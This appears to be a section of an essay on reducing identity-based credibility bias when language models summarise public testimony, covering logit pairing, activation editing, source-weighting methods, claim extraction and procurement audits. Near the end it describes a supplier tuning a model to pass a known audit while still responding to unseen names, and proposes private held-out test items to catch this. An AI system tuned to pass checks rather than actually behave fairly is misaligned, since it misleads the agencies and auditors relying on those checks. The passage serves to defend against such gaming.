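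Logit pairing penalises the model directly for treating the two versions differently. A logit is the model's score before conversion to a probability p, and for a yes-or-no question it equals ln[p / (1 − p)]. The training process minimises

loss = Σ ℓ(f(x), y) + λ Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|,

where the first sum measures errors in the predictions f(x) against the correct answers y, g is the logit, and x′ is the same text with a different identity. If the model puts the chance that a letter is substantive at 0.8 for an analyst and 0.6 for a vendor, the logits are 1.39 and 0.41, and the pair adds 0.98λ to the loss. The setting λ determines how much accuracy the developer will give up to close the gap.

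Garg and colleagues used this kind of penalty on their toxicity classifier, which then missed some comments whose toxicity probably depended on the identity word. For testimony, developers can reduce such errors by pairing only texts whose credibility should stay the same after the swap. They might pair texts that differ only in a name, but leave out pairs that change a nurse into a visitor. They have to choose these pairs before training. An agency that rents a commercial model may be unable to retrain it.

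### Editing the internal representation of identity

A model's internal activity at each step is a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Karvonen and Marks looked for the direction in that space that separates texts about white people from texts about Black people. They averaged the model's activity over each set of texts, subtracted one average from the other and rescaled the result to a vector u of length 1. They then found the midpoint b between the two groups along that direction. While the model reads a résumé, the program replaces its activity v with

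v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

If the white average along u is 3 and the Black average is 1, the midpoint is 2. Résumés at 2.8 and 1.1 along u both move to 2. Activity at right angles to u does not change. Karvonen and Marks made this correction for race and gender at every word and in every layer of the model.

They tested the edit in hiring, on four open models (Gemma 2 27B, two sizes of Gemma 3, and Mistral Small 24B). It reduced gaps in interview rates to under 2.5 percentage points in every case and under 1 point in most. They had found the directions using short artificial scenarios that stated race or signalled it through names, but the edit also worked on real résumés where only a college suggested race. The original gaps favoured Black and female applicants, so the edit removed an advantage those groups had.

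The edit lowered accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma 2, 1.1 for the larger Gemma 3 and 3.7 for the smaller one. When the original prompts produced no bias, the edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points. A cruder edit that set the projection to zero left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

Nguyen and Tan had less success with a related method. They trained a program to find a 500-dimensional part of Gemma 2B's activity that represents race, then replaced each applicant's values there with the average across applicants. The bias score fell from 13.5 to 5.8 in university admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 in hiring. But when they used the edit learned on paragraphs on the same kind of application written as a bulleted list, the acceptance rate fell from 41 to 4 percent. The bias score also fell, mainly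 because the model accepted so few applicants.

It is unclear why one edit carried over to new settings and the other did not. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and a single direction for each attribute, and they edited every layer, while Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the end of the prompt. Nobody appears to have tried either method on public comments, where race is sometimes the subject of the testimony. If a letter reports that inspectors fine Black vendors more often than white ones, an edit that blurs the difference between Black and white at every word could distort the model's reading of the complaint. Neither an MMLU score nor a test on résumés would reveal this problem. Such edits also require access to a model's internal activity, which providers of closed models do not normally give their customers.

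### Weights learned from a track record

All these methods try to make identity matter less. Another approach weights each source by its accuracy, which is hard to measure because the correct answers are usually unknown. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates the true answers and each source's error rates together. They intended it for cases in which several clinicians assess the same patient and no one can say who is right.

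In its simplest form, the procedure starts by taking the majority answer to each question as true. It then estimates each source's accuracy from how often the source agreed with those answers. It recalculates how likely each answer is, giving more weight to sources with higher estimated accuracy, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. For a yes-or-no question on which either answer is equally likely beforehand, the odds that "yes" is true are the product of r / (1 − r) over the sources who said yes, divided by the same product over those who said no, where r is a source's estimated accuracy. The full model gives each source separate error rates for each true answer, so it can represent someone who often misses a problem but rarely reports one that isn't there.

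This works well when sources make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that three analysts and two street vendors report whether inspectors demand unofficial fees at ten markets. The analysts all rely on one official document, which is wrong about four of the markets. The vendors are right about all ten. At those four markets, the majority is wrong by three votes to two.

| Source | Actually right | Agrees with the majority |
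|---|---|---|
| Each analyst | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Each vendor | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The procedure has the two groups' reliability exactly backwards. To avoid estimates of 100 percent, statisticians often add one right and one wrong answer to each record, which gives the analysts an accuracy of 11/12 and the vendors 7/12. At a disputed market, the odds in favour of the analysts' answer are then

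11³ / 1.4² ≈ 679.

A majority of three to two has become more than 99.8 percent certainty in the wrong answer.

Further rounds do not correct it. If errors are independent, three people are much less likely than two to make the same four mistakes, so the model favors the explanation in which only two people made them. Each vendor has a reliability of 1 and a credibility of about 0.58, a deficit of 0.42 on the measure proposed by Quaresmini and colleagues. An auditor who used the procedure's own accuracy estimates to measure reliability would find no deficit.

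Checking some answers independently can make the method work. If an investigator visits two of the four disputed markets and the agency enters those answers as known, repeated rounds raise the vendors' estimated accuracy until their answers outweigh the opposing ones at the other two markets as well. One visit is not enough in this example. The agency should therefore check disputed questions first, because it can't learn which group is more reliable from questions on which everyone agrees.

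Most people who write to an agency do so only once, so they have no track record. Pooling the records of everyone in an occupation would provide one, but it would mean judging individuals by group statistics, which raises the objections discussed earlier. The method suits journal reviewers or regular monitors better, because they answer many questions of the same kind.

### Extracting claims before combining them

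A system can also separate reading a letter from deciding how much it counts. It first lists each contributor's claims, then combines them by a stated rule, and uses a language model only to write up the result.

Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, built such a system for film reviews. One model recorded whether each critic was positive or negative about seven aspects of a film, such as the plot and the performances. The system then used a formula to find the set of verdicts with the smallest total distance from the critics' views, and a model turned those verdicts into prose. They report that some models, including GPT-5, could weigh conflicting reviews reasonably well while writing, but others did much worse. Fixing the verdicts beforehand made the results more consistent across models.

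A stated rule can still be bad for minorities. If six critics like the plot and four dislike it, a positive verdict disagrees with four people and a negative verdict with six. A rule that minimises the sum of disagreements therefore gives a positive verdict, just as a majority vote would. A rule that minimises the largest disagreement with any single critic produces a tie, which the system of Aghaebe and colleagues would average into a mixed verdict. For a public consultation, it might be better to report every distinct claim along with the number of people who made it. Stating the rule lets people see this choice and argue about it.

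The approach can also keep identity visible without leaving its effect to the model. Each extracted claim can carry a tag such as "first-hand report from someone who works at the site", and the rule can set how much weight that tag adds, so anyone can see any extra weight the nurse's report gets over the visitor's.

Prejudice can still enter when the model extracts the claims. A model might list five claims from a letter signed by an analyst and three from the same letter signed by a vendor. The results of an identity swap at this stage are easy to interpret because the tester can compare the two lists item by item instead of relying on a similarity score.

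Zhao and colleagues tested a similar separation on the pairs of answers that strict rubrics had turned into ties. A first request converted the answers into records of their conclusions, supporting steps and omissions, with source labels removed, and a second request compared the records. Every model then chose the more complete answer at least 96.5 percent of the time and never chose the weaker one because of its sources. With the commercial models, this cost 5.3 to 5.9 times as much as a single request. Recording omissions is also part of judging the answers, so a mistake in the first request would carry through to the verdict.

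### Fricker's correction by the hearer

Fricker's remedy is a virtue she calls testimonial justice. A hearer who suspects that prejudice has lowered their trust in a speaker should raise it to what it would have been without the prejudice. If the hearer cannot tell how far to raise it, they can hold off judging and look for more evidence.

An aggregation system could imitate this by adding points to the scores of a group that an audit has found it marks down. An audit seems to supply the number that a human hearer lacks, but an average is a poor guide to individual letters. In the four-text example, identity B scored 4, 1, 6 and 1 points below identity A, an average of 3. Adding 3 points to everything B signs gives these results:

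| Text | Signed by A | Signed by B, plus 3 | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 69 | B is 1 behind |
| 2 | 62 | 64 | B is 2 ahead |
| 3 | 81 | 78 | B is 3 behind |
| 4 | 55 | 57 | B is 2 ahead |

The average gap is now zero, but no letter has the right correction. The average is uncertain too, since it comes from only four texts.

Even if the swap effect were measured exactly, it would still be unclear how much weight to add, because part of the effect may be a warranted difference or a credibility excess for A. A fixed correction also goes out of date when the provider changes the model. It can even have the wrong sign from the start, because some recent models already favour minority names in hiring. An official who knows about the problem but not about the correction might also compensate a second time.

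Fricker's advice to seek more evidence is easier to follow, because the system only has to detect that the signature matters, without estimating how much credibility the writer deserves. When a letter's score changes by more than a few points under different signatures, the system can send the letter to a person, who reads it in full.

### Anderson's case for institutional remedies

In a 2012 paper, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that individual virtue is not enough to correct unfair judgments of credibility. People are often unaware of their prejudices, and correcting for them takes constant effort. Some credibility deficits arise even when no hearer is prejudiced, for example when unequal schooling denies a group the accent and qualifications that others treat as signs of competence. She compares relying on each hearer's virtue to relying on private charity to deal with mass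 poverty, and argues for redesigning institutions instead.

Anderson's argument applies to language models with little change, though she was not writing about them. An official who reads only a summary cannot correct for a prejudice that affected what the summary left out. The agency has to correct for it through how it collects, checks and buys.

The simplest change is to show contributors how the system represented their testimony. An agency could email each contributor the summary of their letter and ask whether it omits or distorts anything. Contributors know what they meant, so this works even for entangled testimony that an identity swap cannot test. When the output is a single report on thousands of letters, the agency could tell each contributor which paragraph covers their point, or that none does.

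Not everyone will answer, and people with little time or unreliable internet access may be the least likely to. In the earlier example of a docket with 10,000 letters from people in low-status jobs, the system dismissed about 145. If a fifth of those writers replied, the agency would learn of 29. It should treat the 29 as a sample and look for similar letters among the rest, instead of correcting only those 29. It should also compare reply rates between groups, because few complaints could mean either that the summaries are good or that few people checked them.

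A right of appeal helps make the check effective. Someone other than the system has to read the original letter before the agency decides, and must have the power to change the summary. A correction made after the agency publishes the final rule may fix the record but can no longer affect the outcome.

Agencies also choose which system to buy. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) certifies cloud services for federal use. Kim and colleagues point out that it covers data security and reliability but not fairness, accuracy or consistency, and they suggest adding fairness benchmarks to existing purchasing procedures. Outside researchers cannot test Docketscope (the Justice Department's comment tool) or a similar tool at the Interior Department, but an agency can require access for testing in its contract.

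A purchasing test should measure accuracy as well as the swap effect, because a model that rejects everyone or calls every comparison a tie shows no swap effect. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measures twelve biases in judge models, including race, gender and authority, and also reports each model's accuracy on unaltered texts. An agency could similarly require that changing a name move a letter's score by less than a stated amount on average, and that the system pick the stronger of two letters at least at a stated rate. It should set both limits before seeing any supplier's results.

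Passing an audit once is weak evidence that a system will pass next year, because providers replace their models and agencies change their prompts. Quaresmini and colleagues recommend tracking credibility deficits over time, because repeated judgements can add up to a lasting difference in whom people believe. But if the same audit is repeated exactly, a supplier who knows that it uses sixteen names and two jobs can train a model to ignore those names and jobs while still responding to others.

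To prevent this, the auditor can keep a private collection of names, jobs, affiliations and texts in dialect, and for each audit draw some that the supplier has never seen. If the swap effect is 0.2 points for the published names and 3 points for the new ones, the supplier has probably tuned the system to the test. The auditor should also vary the format of the letters, since Nguyen and Tan tested an edit that failed when a paragraph became a list.

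Yin and colleagues tested corrections based on feedback from a program that other researchers had trained to detect four biases in judge models' verdicts. On three biases the program had not encountered in training, its feedback made results worse in five of nine tests, though by less than 3 percentage points each time. It also made results worse in three of twelve tests on biases it had been trained to detect, all involving the order of the answers. Unfamiliarity therefore cannot explain every failure, so an auditor needs to retest the familiar signals as well as the new ones.
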